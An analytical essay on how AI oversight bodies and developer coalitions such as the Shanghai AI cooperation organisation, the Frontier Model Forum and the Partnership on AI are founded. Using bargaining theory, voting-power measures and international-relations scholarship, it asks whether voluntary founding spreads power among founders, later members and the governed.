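# How shared AI oversight bodies and developer coalitions are founded, and whether voluntary founding spreads power

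## Founding modes and the places where power sits

An AI oversight body is an organisation through which several states or companies set rules for artificial intelligence, test AI systems or collect advice about them. Consortia of AI developers do some of the same work among themselves. More than a hundred international institutions already deal with AI governance in some way, according to an inventory that underlies the comparison in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (Guey, Bougault and colleagues, 2026). On 16 July 2026, 29 states signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, becoming its founding members (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement*, 2026). Ten weeks later, The Information reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning their own standards body,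 without government oversight (*Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*).

No law required anyone to take part in either founding. People often expect a voluntary body to spread power more widely than one imposed by a government. That expectation is reasonable, but it is hard to judge without knowing whose consent the founders needed and which part of the body actually makes the decisions.

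### Four founding modes

A body can be founded in four ways. In a negotiated charter, the future members bargain over a founding text, and any of them may refuse to join. Governments negotiated the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI this way, and it binds only the parties that ratify it. In an industry agreement, companies found a body by contract or incorporation although no law requires them to, as Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did with the Frontier Model Forum, a group concerned with the safety of the most capable models.

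State initiative means one government, or a small group of them, designs the body and then invites others to join. China announced the Shanghai organisation in July 2025, with the host city already chosen, and no country formally announced its membership until the signing a year later, according to The Straits Times' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body*. The remaining mode is imposition, in which law or pressure binds parties whether or not they consent. In November 2026 the Australian government said it would legislate safety duties for every frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable general AI models) that wishes to operate in the country, with a new regulator and "significant penalties". These duties have been announced but not yet imposed, and there is no draft bill yet, according to the law firm Piper Alderman's note *Mandatory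 AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026).

Scholars of international relations made similar distinctions long before AI. Young (1982), in *Regime dynamics*, sorted international regimes, roughly the standing rules by which states handle an issue, into spontaneous, negotiated and imposed orders. Spontaneous orders, which nobody sets out to create, have no real counterpart among bodies with a charter and staff. State initiative falls between negotiated and imposed orders because the invited states may decline, but if they bargain, they do so over a text that somebody else drafted.

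Real foundings mix the modes. On 29 September 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (the AI arm of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page pact that calls for outside evaluators and independent board oversight. It looks like state initiative because President Trump gathered the signatories, but *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes its content as self-regulation. The six companies have since agreed to coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, according to TNOnline's *EUA*. There is also a trace of imposition, since the pact refers vaguely to future "laws or regulations" and any company deciding whether to sign had to weigh the chance of them. The Paris call for AI safety and security, of November 2026, mixes the modes differently, with six governments and ten companies signing the same declaration,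 as BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports.

### Founders, later members and the governed

Founding members sign at the start and may hold privileges that later members never get. Later members join a body whose rules already exist, so they can accept or decline the terms but can seldom change them. The governed are everyone subject to the body's decisions, whether or not they are members. These groups overlap, since a company that helps write a standard usually has to meet it.

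The difference between founders and later members can be small. Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed the Shanghai agreement on 31 July, fifteen days after the ceremony, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). Whether the delay matters depends on what, if anything, the agreement reserves for the first signatories.

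The distinction between members and the governed usually matters more, because a body can be voluntary for its founders and imposed on everyone else. The three companies' plan shows how this might happen. According to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, Meta and many developers of open models, which anyone can download, would probably stay outside the first round of assessments. They could still come under the standards later if their models reached a capability level set by the new body itself. No law would compel them to comply, but if large customers or insurers began to ask for the body's certificate, a developer could hardly do business without one, and its consent would mean little.

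Most states have taken no part in the major AI governance initiatives. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) counts participation in seven of them. Of the 193 members of the United Nations, 7 took part in all seven, 68 in some, and 118 in none. Most of the 118 are in the Global South. These counts are limited evidence of who holds power, because a state that skips a declaration is not thereby subject to it, and one that attends may have no influence.

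### Nine places to look

Votes are one of nine places where power can sit, and outcomes often depend more on one of the others, even though people reading a charter tend to look at the voting rule.

*Admission* comes first, because whoever sets the entry test decides who can vote on everything later. Guey and colleagues coded fifteen AI governance instruments and institutions by how they admit members. Four screen by shared values, four are open to any state, three are regional, three are clubs, and one (the OECD's AI principles) screens by capability. The Global Partnership on AI, which a group of mostly advanced economies launched in 2020, screens for democratic values. The Shanghai organisation's proposed design had no such test, so any sovereign state could join.

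A vote helps carry a decision, while a veto stops one, so a member with a veto can preserve the status quo indefinitely but cannot get anything done alone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, provides for an Executive Council that makes proactive decisions by consensus. Each council member may also veto decisions of the treaty's technical body. This spreads power about as evenly as possible among council members, but a party without a council seat has no such veto.

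A *reserved seat* is a board seat that the charter gives to a named member or class of members. Its holder does not have to win elections. Reserved seats can also fix a share of the board's votes. For example, three reserved seats on a board of five remain a majority however many members join later. Control of the *agenda* is less visible. Whoever has it decides which proposals come to a vote and how they are worded, and can therefore block a proposal without having to win a vote.

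*Money* gives funders power mostly because they can threaten to withdraw it. Under the draft treaty, council members pay for the regular budget and also decide how to divide the bill. Depending on companies for money can be more awkward. In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, proposed that the United States create an organisation to test the most powerful systems before release. He wrote that its funding would "likely mostly come from industry", according to CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body*. The reason was that good engineers and large-scale computing are expensive, but the arrangement would leave developers paying the people who examine them.

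The *staff* draft the standards, run the tests and remember why the members adopted earlier rules. Founders have an advantage here because they can choose the first chief executive before anyone else joins. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the working group behind the three companies' plan was already considering names in September 2026.

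*Access to information and models* matters more for AI than for many older subjects of regulation, because an overseer who cannot examine a model depends on what its developer chooses to disclose. The companies that signed the Paris call promised to permit some independent testing, while Australia's proposal would require companies to allow independent evaluation. An evaluator whom a company would rather keep out would be in a much stronger position under the Australian requirement.

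The last two places where power sits are *exit* and the *amendment rule*. Members of a voluntary body can usually leave, but threatening to do so gives a member power only if its departure would matter to the others. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* notes that some major countries can dominate key agendas or even withdraw from them, which weakens the authority of the common rules. The amendment rule determines how long the founding bargain lasts. Young counted shifts in the underlying structure of power among the main pressures that change a regime. A strict amendment rule resists that pressure, so founders may keep their privileges long after they have lost the strength that won them.

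Counting a body's formal features is no substitute for looking in these places. Guey and colleagues also scored their fifteen cases from 0 to 5 for formal features, with one point each for a published charter, a permanent office, a budget, voting rules and a clear definition of membership. The EU's AI Act scored 5, the Global Partnership on AI scored 4, and the Shanghai organisation, which was still only a proposal in June 2026, scored 1. The score is a good way to tell a working institution from an announcement, but a body controlled entirely by one member could still earn all five points.

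### A small charter with equal votes

An invented example makes this concrete. Three frontier developers, A, B and C, found a standards body, and two smaller companies, D and E, join a year later. The charter has five clauses:

1. Each member has one vote, and three votes pass a rule.
2. A committee of A, B and C decides by majority which proposals go to a vote.
3. The yearly budget is $10 million, of which A pays $6 million and each of the others $1 million.
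4. Any member may leave on three months' notice.
5. Any change to the charter needs the consent of A, B and C.

Under clause 1 alone, the members are equal. Any three can pass a rule, and each member belongs to six of the ten possible trios. But if C, D and E want compulsory testing before release and A and B do not, the committee rejects the proposal by two to one and the members never vote on it, even though it has the three votes it needs. The same happens to any trio made up of D, E and one founder, so three of the ten possible majorities cannot pass a rule on their own. A, B and C can pass whatever they agree on without asking D or E.

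C, D and E might then try to abolish the committee, but clause 5 lets A or B stop them. Clause 4 favors A, though it looks fair. If D leaves, the body loses a tenth of its budget, but if A leaves, the other four must each pay $2.5 million instead of $1 million to keep the work going. A can probably win a fair number of arguments, even against B and C, by hinting that it might give notice.

Some of the power in a body like this would not appear in the charter. Levy, Young and Zurn (1995), in *The Study of International Regimes*, distinguish how formal a regime's rules are from how far the parties' expectations converge on them. They call a regime a "dead letter" when it has explicit rules but expectations do not converge, as with the many truce agreements in Bosnia. They call it "tacit" when the parties follow informal rules without a formal text, as the European powers did under the nineteenth-century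 balance of power. In the invented body, a shared understanding that A always picks the chief executive would be a tacit rule, and would give A more power than its vote does. A committee under clause 2 that never met would be a dead letter, and D and E would be better off than a reader of the charter would expect.

### The claim about consent

The argument for voluntary founding is strong and rests on the right to refuse. A new body needs certain parties because they own the models, the chips or the money, or because its rules would carry no authority without them. Such a party will sign only if the agreement beats its outside option, meaning what it gets if it stays away, so the others must offer it something. Because promises of fair treatment are easy to break later, a prudent party will hold out for a vote, a veto or a seat with which it can defend itself. Every party whose signature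 the body needs can make the same demand, so no single party ends up with all the power. When a body is imposed, the parties have no signature to withhold, and the founder doesn't have to offer them anything in return.

If that is right, power should be most widely spread under negotiated charters and industry agreements, less so under state initiative, and least under imposition. We can use bargaining theory and numerical measures of voting power to determine more exactly when this reasoning holds.

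Whether voluntary founding spreads power depends largely, however, on what "spreading power" means. It could mean that no founder can run the body alone. It could mean that later members get the same terms as founders, or catch up in time. Or it could mean that the governed have a say, including those who never joined. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, had similar distinctions in mind when he accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel". In a passage that CNA quotes, he wrote that the dispute over AI rules is about "who writes them, who gets to participate and whose interests the rules are protecting".

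The argument from refusal directly supports only the claim that voluntary founding spreads power among founders. Later members can refuse too, but by then the body is running without them and may lose little if they stay away. People the body governs who are not members were never asked to agree. For them, imposition might even be the better mode. A law such as the one Australia plans has to pass a parliament that Australians elect, and they can vote out the government that proposed it. They have no comparable power over a standard that three American companies agree among themselves. But foreign developers bound by the law would have no vote in Australia, so whether imposition is better depends on who is being governed.

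Five questions bring most of this to the surface for any particular body:

1. Who could refuse, and what would a refusal have cost them and the others?
2. Who was absent, whether by choice or for want of an invitation?
3. Who votes, and who can block?
4. Who pays?
5. Who can change the charter?

Each of the six companies in the White House accord could refuse to join, at some risk of tougher regulation. The signatories do not include Microsoft, which helped found the Forum through which they now coordinate, or any developer from outside the United States. Nobody votes, because the commitments apply to each company separately. Each is to hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026, and presumably pay for it, and aims to have an independent committee of its own board review compliance by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*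 that the September text contained no dates, and that the companies and the administration's AI task force added them at a meeting in December. The pledges remain voluntary and set no date by which the auditors must finish. No signatory gained power over another, and the people who would bear the consequences of a failure had no part in the arrangement except through the government that convened it.

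## Why consent at the founding might spread power, and why it might not

In *The Calculus of Consent*, Buchanan and Tullock (1962) turned the idea that a right to refuse protects its holder into a theory of voting rules. They imagine a member who must choose, before any particular decision comes up, how many members have to agree before the group acts. The member weighs two costs. *External costs* are the losses it expects from decisions that others take against its interests. They fall as the required number of votes rises and reach zero under unanimity, because any member can block a decision that would harm it. *Decision-making costs* are the time and effort of reaching agreement, and they rise with the required number of votes.

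They rise most steeply near unanimity. If any three votes out of five are enough, the others can work around a member who asks for too much. If all five must agree, every member controls something the group cannot do without, namely its own consent, and stubbornness pays. Invented figures for a body of five show the trade-off:

| Votes required | Expected external costs | Expected decision-making costs | Total |
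|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| 2 | 30 | 2 | 32 |
| 3 | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| 4 | 6 | 12 | 18 |
| 5 | 0 | 40 | 40 |

This member prefers a rule of four votes. It will sometimes be outvoted, but it would lose more from stalled negotiations if every member had a veto. The rule a member prefers depends on the stakes. Members who fear that a body could take away their property will want something close to unanimity, however slow it is, and a developer might want the same from a body that could halt the release of its models.

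Founders can therefore agree unanimously to a body that does not decide unanimously. *The Rule of Unanimity*, a later chapter of the same book, gives the example of many owners drilling into one pool of oil. An owner with unusually modern equipment wants joint limits on drilling, but expects the majority to set quotas that suit older equipment. The owner may still accept majority voting if bargaining over every quota would cost more than the occasional defeat. Once the owner has consented to the founding, its only protection against later quotas is the voting rule.

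### When founders can predict who will win

The argument depends largely on two assumptions. Founders must be uncertain which side of later votes they will be on, like players who settle the rules of a game before the cards are dealt. They must also be roughly equal, without differences that would let permanent coalitions form. Buchanan and Tullock argue that, on economic motives alone, members of a dominant group would never rationally choose rules that gave weaker parties an equal part in decisions. They add that their theory allows considerable diversity as long as coalitions keep shifting.

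Founders of an AI body may often fail the first test. A company that trains the most capable models can predict that it will be subject to most testing rules, and a state without any such company can predict that it won't be. Each would then choose a voting rule with particular decisions in mind.

It also matters whose agreement counts. A contributor to a Liberty Fund forum (2015) on Buchanan's work distinguishes individual unanimity, under which any group that agrees may go ahead, from collective unanimity, under which everyone in the political community must authorize an action. Buchanan and Tullock at least implicitly assume collective unanimity. Most voluntary bodies have only individual unanimity, so a party outside the group lacks collective unanimity's guarantee of zero external costs, even though nobody has forced it to do anything.

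### A leading power that ties its own hands

*After Victory* (Ikenberry, 2000), a book about the settlements that follow great wars, offers a reason why even a dominant founder might share power. A state that has won such a war can dominate the weaker states, abandon them, or try to use its position to build an order they accept. To win their acceptance, it has to calm their fear of being dominated or abandoned, which it can do by joining institutions that limit how it uses its strength. Ikenberry calls this "strategic restraint". In return, the weaker states commit to rules that suit the leader and may outlast its advantage.

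A leader that expects its lead to fade can gain by accepting common rules, as an invented example with two periods shows. Suppose the leader and a group of weaker states produce 80 units per period if they contend for advantage and 100 if they cooperate under the rules. In the first period, while the leader is strong, it would get 60 from contention and the others 20. In the second, after it has declined, it would get 25 and the others 55. The rules would give each side 50 in both periods. The leader would then collect a total of 100 under the rules instead of 85, giving up 10 in the first period to gain 25 in the second. The others would collect 100 instead of 75. But if the leader expected to stay strong, it could get 120 by contending and would have no reason to accept the rules.

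The bargain is fragile because the leader could gain 10 by breaking it early on, and the others could gain 5 by breaking it later. Ikenberry acknowledges that weaker states might wait for a better deal instead of locking themselves in if they expect the leader to decline. In this example they should join, because by waiting they would lose 30 in the first period and gain 5 in the second. If the leader declined faster, waiting could be the better choice.

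Ikenberry thinks such bargains are more likely when the gap in power is very large, because the leader has more restraint to offer and the weaker states have more to fear. He thinks democracy also makes them more likely, because open politics lets other states see what the leader is doing and argue with it. Britain was the leading power after 1815, but only limited institutions resulted, which Ikenberry attributes to the undemocratic governments involved. Between 1944 and 1951 the United States led the founding of the Bretton Woods institutions (the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank), the United Nations and NATO.

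The American case only partly fits the theory. Ikenberry concedes that the United States tried to lock others in while leaving itself as free as it could. In a later essay, he describes the Trump administration's "radical assault" on the postwar order. If a leader can attack the institutions it founded, they evidently did not bind it very tightly, at least at home. Even a successful bargain spreads power only for a time. In the example, the weaker states get 30 more than they otherwise would while the leader is strong, but once the leader has declined, the same rules give them less than their strength would win.

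A leader also does not have to seek everyone's consent. In Stone, Slantchev and London's (2008) mathematical model, states choose how many partners to have and how deeply to cooperate. A large leading state in the model forms a narrow coalition of states that contribute a great deal. Such a leader may restrain itself toward its partners while offering nothing to other states.

### How a bargain can benefit everyone and stay unequal

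Neither line of argument settles how much a party gets for its consent. The mathematician John Nash proposed a solution for two parties in 1950, and Vohra and Ray (2025), in *Nash Bargaining in Coalitional Games*, state it for any number. For each party, take the payoff under a proposed agreement and subtract what that party would get without one. Multiply the results, and choose the division that makes the product as large as possible:

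(x₁ − d₁) × (x₂ − d₂) × … × (xₙ − dₙ)

Here x is a party's payoff and d is its outside option. If the parties can transfer gains among themselves one for one, as they can with money, the product is largest when all the differences are equal. Every party therefore gets its outside option plus an equal part of the surplus. Where T is the total and D the sum of all the outside options, each party receives:

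xᵢ = dᵢ + (T − D) / n

Suppose that X, Y and Z can found a body worth 100 in total. Without it, X would get 50 and the others 10 each, so founding it creates a surplus of 30. Splitting that surplus equally gives each party 10 more, for shares of 60, 20 and 20. The product of the gains is 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000. Moving to 62, 19 and 19 would lower it to 12 × 9 × 9 = 972.

All three parties consent and all three gain, with Y and Z doubling what they had. X's part of the total falls from 71% to 60%, so consent has reduced the inequality somewhat, but most of it remains, and X is still 40 ahead of each of the others. X, Y and Z have an equal right to refuse, but some would do better than others after refusing. If Y found an alternative worth 25, the surplus would shrink to 15 and the shares would become 55, 30 and 15. Y would gain 10 without any change in its formal rights, and half of that gain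 would come from Z's share.

Economists disagree about whether to subtract outside options in this way. If X can collect its 50 only by leaving the talks for good, and all three get nothing while the talks continue, then X's threat to leave is credible only when the proposed deal gives it less than 50. On this view, which Vohra and Ray trace to experimental work by Binmore, Shaked and Sutton in 1989, an outside option sets a minimum share. An equal division would give X only 33, so the others must raise its share to 50 and split the rest equally, getting 25 each. This is much better for Y and Z than subtraction, though X still gets twice as much as either.

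Vohra and Ray apply the same idea to groups that might break away. In the earlier example, X, Y and Z received 60, 20 and 20. If X and Y could found a smaller body worth 85 to them, they would reject a deal that gave them 80 together, so the solution would shift to 62.5, 22.5 and 15. Z would lose a quarter of its share, though none of its rights, because the others could do fairly well without it. If the smaller body were worth only 75, their threat to leave would not change the division.

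Actual founders also have to guess what the others would do if talks failed. *How Uncertainty About Outside Options Impedes International Cooperation* examines agreements that weaken some states' outside options, so that the other parties must compensate them. States that are not vulnerable then have a reason to claim they are, either to receive compensation or to avoid paying it. A founder can therefore get good terms by convincing the others that it is vulnerable, even if it is not. The same uncertainty can prevent deep cooperation that would have made everyone better off.

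Krasner, in *Global Communications and National Power*, found disputes with this structure in broadcasting, telecommunications and the radio spectrum. States mostly disagreed about which point to choose on the *Pareto frontier*, the set of outcomes from which nobody can gain unless somebody else loses. In the example above, 52, 24 and 24 is on the frontier, and so is 76, 12 and 12. Both give all three parties more than their outside options, so requiring consent does not determine which is chosen. In the disputes Krasner studied, relative power determined the choice, according to him. States created common rules for the radio spectrum and telecommunications, where no state could settle the distribution alone, and those rules changed as national power shifted. They created no common rules for broadcasting and remote sensing (observation of the earth from space), where power was very unequal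 and states disagreed on basic principles.

### Joining freely and ending up worse off

The argument so far assumes that every party that signs does better than it did before the talks. *Rationalist Approaches to International Cooperation* (Gruber 1999) questions this assumption, arguing that a party may rationally join a voluntary arrangement even if it expects to be worse off than before the arrangement existed. This can happen when other parties have *go-it-alone power*, meaning that they can found a body without the others and so worsen the position of those who stay out.

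Suppose an outsider's position is worth 20 units before any body exists. The other parties then found one and move their business into it, which reduces the outsider's position to 5. If the outsider's entry would create another 10 units, and the members bargain with it as a single party, Nash's solution splits those 10 equally. The outsider would then have 10 if it joined, its existing 5 plus 5 from the split. Nobody has threatened it, and refusing would be irrational because joining gives it twice what it would get by staying out. It still ends up with half of what it had before the body was founded.

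The outsider's loss depends on how much the members want it to join. If its entry created 40 units instead of 10, it would join for 25 and be better off than before. It would break even if its entry created 30, so go-it-alone power most hurts the parties that members need least. The outsider could have insisted on at least 20 units if the founding had required its signature.

In *Ruling the World*, Gruber applies the theory to European monetary union and the North American Free Trade Agreement. Gruber argues that those who benefited from each arrangement would in many cases have kept benefiting if their less fortunate partners had left, which is why those partners stayed. This is hard to verify because nobody can observe how the losers would have fared if the arrangement had never existed. Still, the theory identifies that counterfactual as the right comparison, whereas comparing members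 with non-members will make almost any voluntary body seem to benefit its members.

Gruber means the argument to cover firms as well as governments. A standard that makes business harder for companies that do not follow it can have a similar effect, which economists call raising rivals' costs.

### Consensus among unequal members

If a body gives every member a veto after the founding, weaker members might recover some of what they lost in the bargaining. The world trade system has long given its members such a veto by making decisions by consensus, meaning that a decision passes if no member formally objects. Steinberg's *In the Shadow of Law or Power?* (2002) distinguishes two ways in which these members bargain. When they bargain by the rules, consensus produces outcomes that benefit everyone and are roughly balanced. When they use power from outside the rules, consensus becomes "invisibly"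 weighted, and its outcomes are lopsided and may leave some members worse off. According to Steinberg, members launched trade rounds by bargaining under the rules, but a launch does not itself create binding law.

A member with little to trade can object once, but it may not be able to hold out for weeks against governments whose markets it needs. *Decision Making in the World Trade Organization* (2005) argues that consensus does not give members equal influence, because they differ in their ability to maintain a veto. There was also an element of go-it-alone power when the World Trade Organization (WTO) replaced the old trade agreement, GATT, in 1995, because developing countries could not stay in the old system and decline the wider obligations of the new one.

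Powerful founders may even prefer equal votes. Kaya (2015) traces how American officials designed the International Trade Organization, a postwar body that never came into operation. They first favored one vote per state, which they thought suited the organization's purposes. When negotiations went against them, especially over the trade restrictions that states with payments problems could use, they proposed weighted votes like those of the International Monetary Fund. They treated weighted votes and the charter's text as two ways to protect their interests, and they returned to equal votes once the draft met their main demands.

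### Measuring the power of a vote

The size of a member's vote can be a poor guide to its power, even considering only the voting rule. The *Banzhaf index* measures how often a member makes the difference. A member has a swing in each coalition that has enough votes to win but would lose if that member left. Its index is its number of swings divided by the total for all members.

Three members, X, Y and Z, have 50, 49 and 1 votes, and the quota is 51. X wins with Y (99 votes), with Z (51) or with both (100). Y and Z together have only 50 votes, so they lose.

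| Winning coalition | Votes | Members whose departure makes it lose |
|---|---|---|
| X, Y | 99 | X, Y |
| X, Z | 51 | X, Z |
| X, Y, Z | 100 | X |

X has three of the five swings, or 60%, while Y and Z have 20% each. Y has 49 times as many votes as Z but no more power. These figures match the shares in the bargaining example only by coincidence. Under unanimity, only the coalition of all three wins, and it loses if any member leaves, so each member has a third of the power.

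The percentages for Y and Z rise only because X loses voting power. If each member is equally likely to vote yes or no, X's vote decides the outcome three-quarters of the time under the quota of 51, and Y's and Z's votes a quarter of the time each. Under unanimity, each member's vote decides the outcome a quarter of the time, so X has lost two-thirds of its voting power and Y and Z have gained none by this measure. Y and Z can each now block a proposal that the other two members support, but can no longer pass one with X alone. Proposals also pass less often, in one of the eight possible patterns of votes instead of three.

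The calculation leaves out who controls the agenda. Suppose only X can make a proposal, and only once. If any member rejects it, all three fall back on their outside options of 50, 10 and 10. X can offer Y and Z slightly more than 10 each and keep nearly 80. X then takes almost the whole surplus, even though the index gives each member a third of the power.

The index also leaves out money. It treats every coalition as equally likely, but a member that depends on X's contributions may never join a coalition that opposes X.

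It also does not account for exit. If Z leaves, taking only one vote in a hundred, and the quota stays at 51, X and Y must agree on everything. Y's index then rises from 20% to 50%, and X's falls from 60% to 50%. X therefore has a good reason to keep Z content, while Y might prefer that Z leave.

### What many organisations chose

In *The Rational Design of International Institutions* (2001), Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal proposed that states choose an institution's features to suit the problems they face. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* summarizes the five dimensions of their framework: who may join, which issues the institution covers, how far it centralizes its work, how members control it (including through voting), and how it adapts. Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal argued that states whose contributions matter most will not accept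 the same voting power as less important ones, and that a large membership favors majority voting.

Blake and Payton (2015), in *Balancing design objectives*, tested these and other expectations. They identified 334 intergovernmental organisations founded between 1944 and 2005, and found clear information on voting for 266. They classified the original rule of each organisation's highest decision-making body as unanimity, majority voting with equal votes, or weighted voting, and excluded nine organisations that had no specified rule. According to Forethought's summary, about 45% of postwar organisations used majority voting, 35% unanimity and 20% weighted voting.

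About four in five, then, gave their members formally equal votes. This favors the optimistic view of consent, at least if one looks only at votes. The exceptions follow a pattern. Holding other features constant, Blake and Payton estimated how various characteristics change the probability of each rule:

| Feature of the organisation | Estimated change in probability |
|---|---|
| Bank or fund | Weighted voting, up 76 percentage points |
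| Regulates a single commodity | Weighted voting, up 30 points |
| A major power among the founders | Weighted voting, up 8 points |
| Concerned with international security | Unanimity, up 48 points |
| Other economic organisation | Unanimity, up 36 points |

Banks need lenders, and commodity agreements need the biggest producers and buyers. These states can do reasonably well alone, so the others give them a larger share of the votes to bring them in. Intelsat, an international satellite consortium, similarly tied votes to use of its system. Having a major power as a member has a surprisingly small effect. It seems to matter more whether the organisation's work depends on contributions from particular members. An AI body that needed a few companies' models or a few states' chips would resemble a commodity agreement in this respect, although the data set contains no such body.

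A unanimity rule was also less likely when there were more founders. Its estimated probability was around 50% with about five founders, roughly 25% at the average of fifteen, and close to zero above forty, where majority voting became almost certain. This fits Buchanan and Tullock's point about the difficulty of getting everyone to agree. The founders' average level of democracy made no significant difference to the voting rule, so the finding does not support the idea that democratic founders choose more equal votes. It also does not refute Ikenberry's separate claim that democracies can bind themselves more credibly.

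A party that the others need can also ask for a protection that helps every member. When bauxite producers founded an association, Australia was the only developed country among them and feared that the others would outvote it. Blake and Payton relate that the others accepted its demand for unanimous decisions so that it would join, which gave every member a veto. If Australia had used its bargaining strength to get a larger vote instead, the members would have had unequal power.

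These data cannot show whether voluntary founding spreads power more than imposition does, because they include almost no imposed organisations. Blake and Payton excluded four organisations that colonial powers had created on behalf of their territories, which were perhaps the closest to imposed bodies. They also recorded only each organisation's original voting rule, although they argue that members rarely replace one voting system with another. The International Monetary Fund, the World Bank and the WTO, for example, have all kept theirs.

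Formal rules may also differ from practice. Almost every international organisation has voting rules in its charter, but many often decide by consensus instead (Payton 2010). Gould (2016), using another data set, found that consensus is increasingly common and suggests that democratic governments like it because it lets them bargain out of public view. Votes still matter, however. On the board of the International Monetary Fund, consensus usually means that directors with enough votes to win already agree, so the others see little point in forcing a vote.

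Voting rules may be flawed partly for reasons unrelated to powerful founders. In *Voting Rules in International Organizations*, Posner and Sykes (2014) consider all the major voting systems unsatisfactory, mainly because it is hard to design a rule that allows efficient decisions and still protects each member's legitimate interests. An unequal voting rule is therefore weak evidence of domination unless the founders had a workable, more equal alternative.

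### When consent should spread power

The two sides agree that consent helps a party whose participation the others need. They disagree about how many parties are needed and what those parties can get in return for taking part.

On the optimistic view, power should spread among founders if each can block the founding rather than only decline to join. It should spread further if they cannot predict who will win later votes. A leader should be willing to accept real limits if it expects its lead to fade and can make a promise the others believe. These conditions are demanding, but a few companies of similar strength might meet most of them if each owns something the others need and none knows which will be ahead in five years.

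On the pessimistic view, the parties that could do best without an agreement would get the best terms in it. Such a party would get a larger vote, a reserved seat or a founding text that suits it, and it may not care which. If a few parties could go ahead without the rest, they would start small, write the rules and admit others later. Those others may then join willingly, even on terms that leave them worse off than before the body existed. Equal votes would not count against this prediction if the founders kept control of the agenda or the budget.

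Ikenberry's and Gruber's theories can both apply to the same leading founder, but they predict different behavior toward weaker parties. In Ikenberry's theory, a leader that seeks lasting consent should offer weaker parties protections that it cannot later withdraw alone. In Gruber's, a leader with go-it-alone power can omit these protections because outsiders will have to join anyway. An amendment rule that lets later members remove the founders' privileges would be good evidence of the bargain Ikenberry describes, especially if the leader accepted the rule while it could still have refused.

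## The Partnership on AI and the Frontier Model Forum

Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta belong to both the Partnership on AI and the Frontier Model Forum, which have very different charters. The Partnership, founded in 2016, reserves half its board for people from outside business. The Forum, founded in 2023, fills its board with officers of its member companies. Both were created by industry agreement. Because they share so many members, comparing them makes it fairly easy to see what a charter does and does not change, although AI had become a very different business by 2023.

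### Half a board for non-profits

On 28 September 2016, researchers from Amazon, Facebook (now Meta), IBM, Microsoft, and Google with its subsidiary DeepMind announced the Partnership at an IBM office in New York, according to Google DeepMind (2016). In the press release, which AmCham Norway reproduces, the founders promised to contribute money and research, share the leadership with outsiders, and give corporate and non-corporate members equal board representation. In Xconomy's *Tech Giants’ Partnership To Explore Ethics, Societal Impacts of AI*, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft promised a "fiercely independent" organisation. The companies did not disclose how much they had pledged.

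The Partnership's founding members were all companies when it was announced, although it now describes its founders as a coalition that included civil society and universities. Outside directors joined in January 2017, when Apple also took a seat. According to the announcement quoted in MacDailyNews (2017), the first full board had six company directors and six "independent" ones, all with equal votes. The independent directors came from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), the MacArthur Foundation, the University of California at Berkeley, the Peterson Institute for International Economics, an association of AI researchers, and OpenAI. The companies had already settled the Partnership's purpose and board structure before these directors joined, and presumably the companies chose them.

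The director from OpenAI was Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic. OpenAI was a non-profit at the time, so his appointment fitted the rule, but it was also developing AI. If we count directors by whether their employers developed AI, the split was seven to five. The bylaws divide the board by the legal form of directors' employers, which is easy to check but can be a poor guide to which side a director will take.

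According to the Partnership on AI's *Transparency and Governance* page, the board approves the overall research strategy and decides on every membership application. Directors do not determine what individual projects conclude, which is meant to stop them from dictating recommendations, including ones that would hurt the founding companies' profits. For much the same reason, companies give money as charitable gifts that they cannot earmark. The original funding came from multi-year grants by the six companies, and every company that joins now contributes yearly. In the Partnership on AI's *PAI annual report 2025* (2026), companies account for 53% of revenue and philanthropies for 47%.

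These protections are sensible. They prevent a company from attaching conditions to its gift, though it can still exert pressure by declining to give again.

The Partnership's decisions don't bind its members, who make no legally binding promises. A company that joins need only "believe in and endeavor to uphold" a set of principles, as *Partnership on AI PAI welcomes first China Baidu member* (2018) reports. The Partnership publishes research and guidance, and asks members to try it. Eighteen supporting organisations have contributed case studies on its framework for synthetic media (images, sound and video that AI has made or altered). This provides modest accountability, since each organisation had to describe what it did.

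### Baidu and Access Now leave

The search company Baidu joined the Partnership on AI in October 2018 as its first Chinese member, which the Partnership welcomed as a step toward becoming more global. Baidu had left by June 2020. Slashdot's *Baidu Breaks Off an AI Alliance Amid Strained US-China Ties* (2020) quotes a report in the technology magazine Wired that linked the departure to tension between the US and China. Terah Lyons, then the Partnership's executive director, said that Baidu had cited a weaker financial outlook and hoped to return in 2021. IndiaAI also relays the financial explanation, along with Baidu's statement that it was discussing a renewal. The 2025 annual report does not list Baidu among the partners.

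Either explanation could be true, or both. In any case, Baidu had little to lose by leaving, because the founding companies and Apple held all the company seats on the Partnership's board. A company that joined later paid its contribution without getting a director.

Access Now, an international organisation that defends human rights online, resigned from the Partnership on AI (PAI) on 13 October 2020 after about a year as a member. When it joined, it had written that ethical principles could only be a first step and that binding safeguards had to follow. Its resignation letter complained of "an increasingly smaller role for civil society to play within PAI". Access Now had not found that the Partnership changed member companies' attitudes or got them to consult civil society systematically. It also wrote that members' views were too far apart to produce anything useful for its own priorities.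 It wanted an outright ban on facial recognition and other biometric technology that allows mass surveillance, and recognised that the Partnership would not take that position.

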